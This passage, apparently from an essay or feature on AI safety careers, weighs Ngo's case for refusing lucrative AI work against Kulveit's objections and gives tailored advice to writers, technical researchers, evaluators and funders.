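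Finally, Ngo thinks people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power, as MIRI and Janus did. This view drew the strongest objections. Jan Kulveit, who helps run a research group in Prague, replied that people get almost no credit for what they don't do. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models much better at acting as agents. It wrote none of them up and went back to theory. He thinks the group might have grown and made its members famous if it had pursued those ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026.

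He added that even Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises, first had to join OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been wiser and stayed away, he would have had no inside knowledge and few listeners, and nobody would cite him as a model of integrity. Ngo concedes that the same is partly true of himself. Kulveit doesn't expect most people to sacrifice themselves for long. He thinks they will gradually come to believe whatever makes their rewards seem harmless, and that clever people will find cleverer justifications.

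Other readers answered that turning down a fortune is no great sacrifice if the alternative is helping to kill everyone, including yourself. Ngo replied that he needs only a small group to behave this way, and that such a group can learn to honour people who turn down jobs. That could work among friends, but strangers can't easily tell whether a researcher refused an offer or never had one. One participant suggested blaming people for harmful work instead, since people leave better records of what they do than of what they decide against.

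Another objection is that strict norms would also rule out good work. One critic agreed that people rationalise, but would rather have a field where people honestly try to estimate the consequences of their work than one that refuses to hear such arguments. He has a point about rules for a whole community, but an individual can still apply a higher standard to arguments that favour the best-paid option.

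### Different work, different advice

Writers, more than other safety researchers, have reason to think about their readers rather than replaceability. Another essay on the dangers of superintelligence probably changes little, but telling officials that a rival is about to win may change more. A writer who raises the fear of a race should therefore check the evidence that the rival is racing and explain why winning might not help.

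Technical researchers can ask who would pay for their work if nobody feared AI. If customers would, as they did for chatbots that follow instructions, a safety researcher probably adds more by working on something else.

Testers have the best case for carrying on, provided they can contain what they test. They need to be free to publish bad news, which is easier for an outside group with its own money than for a team whose manager wants to launch the model. One participant in the discussion thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would do more good if they left to work for an independent or government evaluator. An outside evaluator can still give a company a good reputation it hasn't earned, so it should say publicly what the company wouldn't let it see.

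The replaceability argument is weakest for funders. MacAskill thought Sophie would do more good as a donor because, if she gave nothing, nobody else would give in her place. The same logic makes funders more responsible for harm. Almost nobody would pay for AGI in 2010, so the people who backed DeepMind can't easily say that others would have done it. Today, buying existing shares in a chip company does little, but Ngo reports that Aschenbrenner's fund recently invested $400 million to break a bottleneck in chip production, which could directly help companies build more AI. Funders are also best placed to answer Kulveit, because they can pay researchers to leave a company, or support a group whose best decision was not to pursue an idea.
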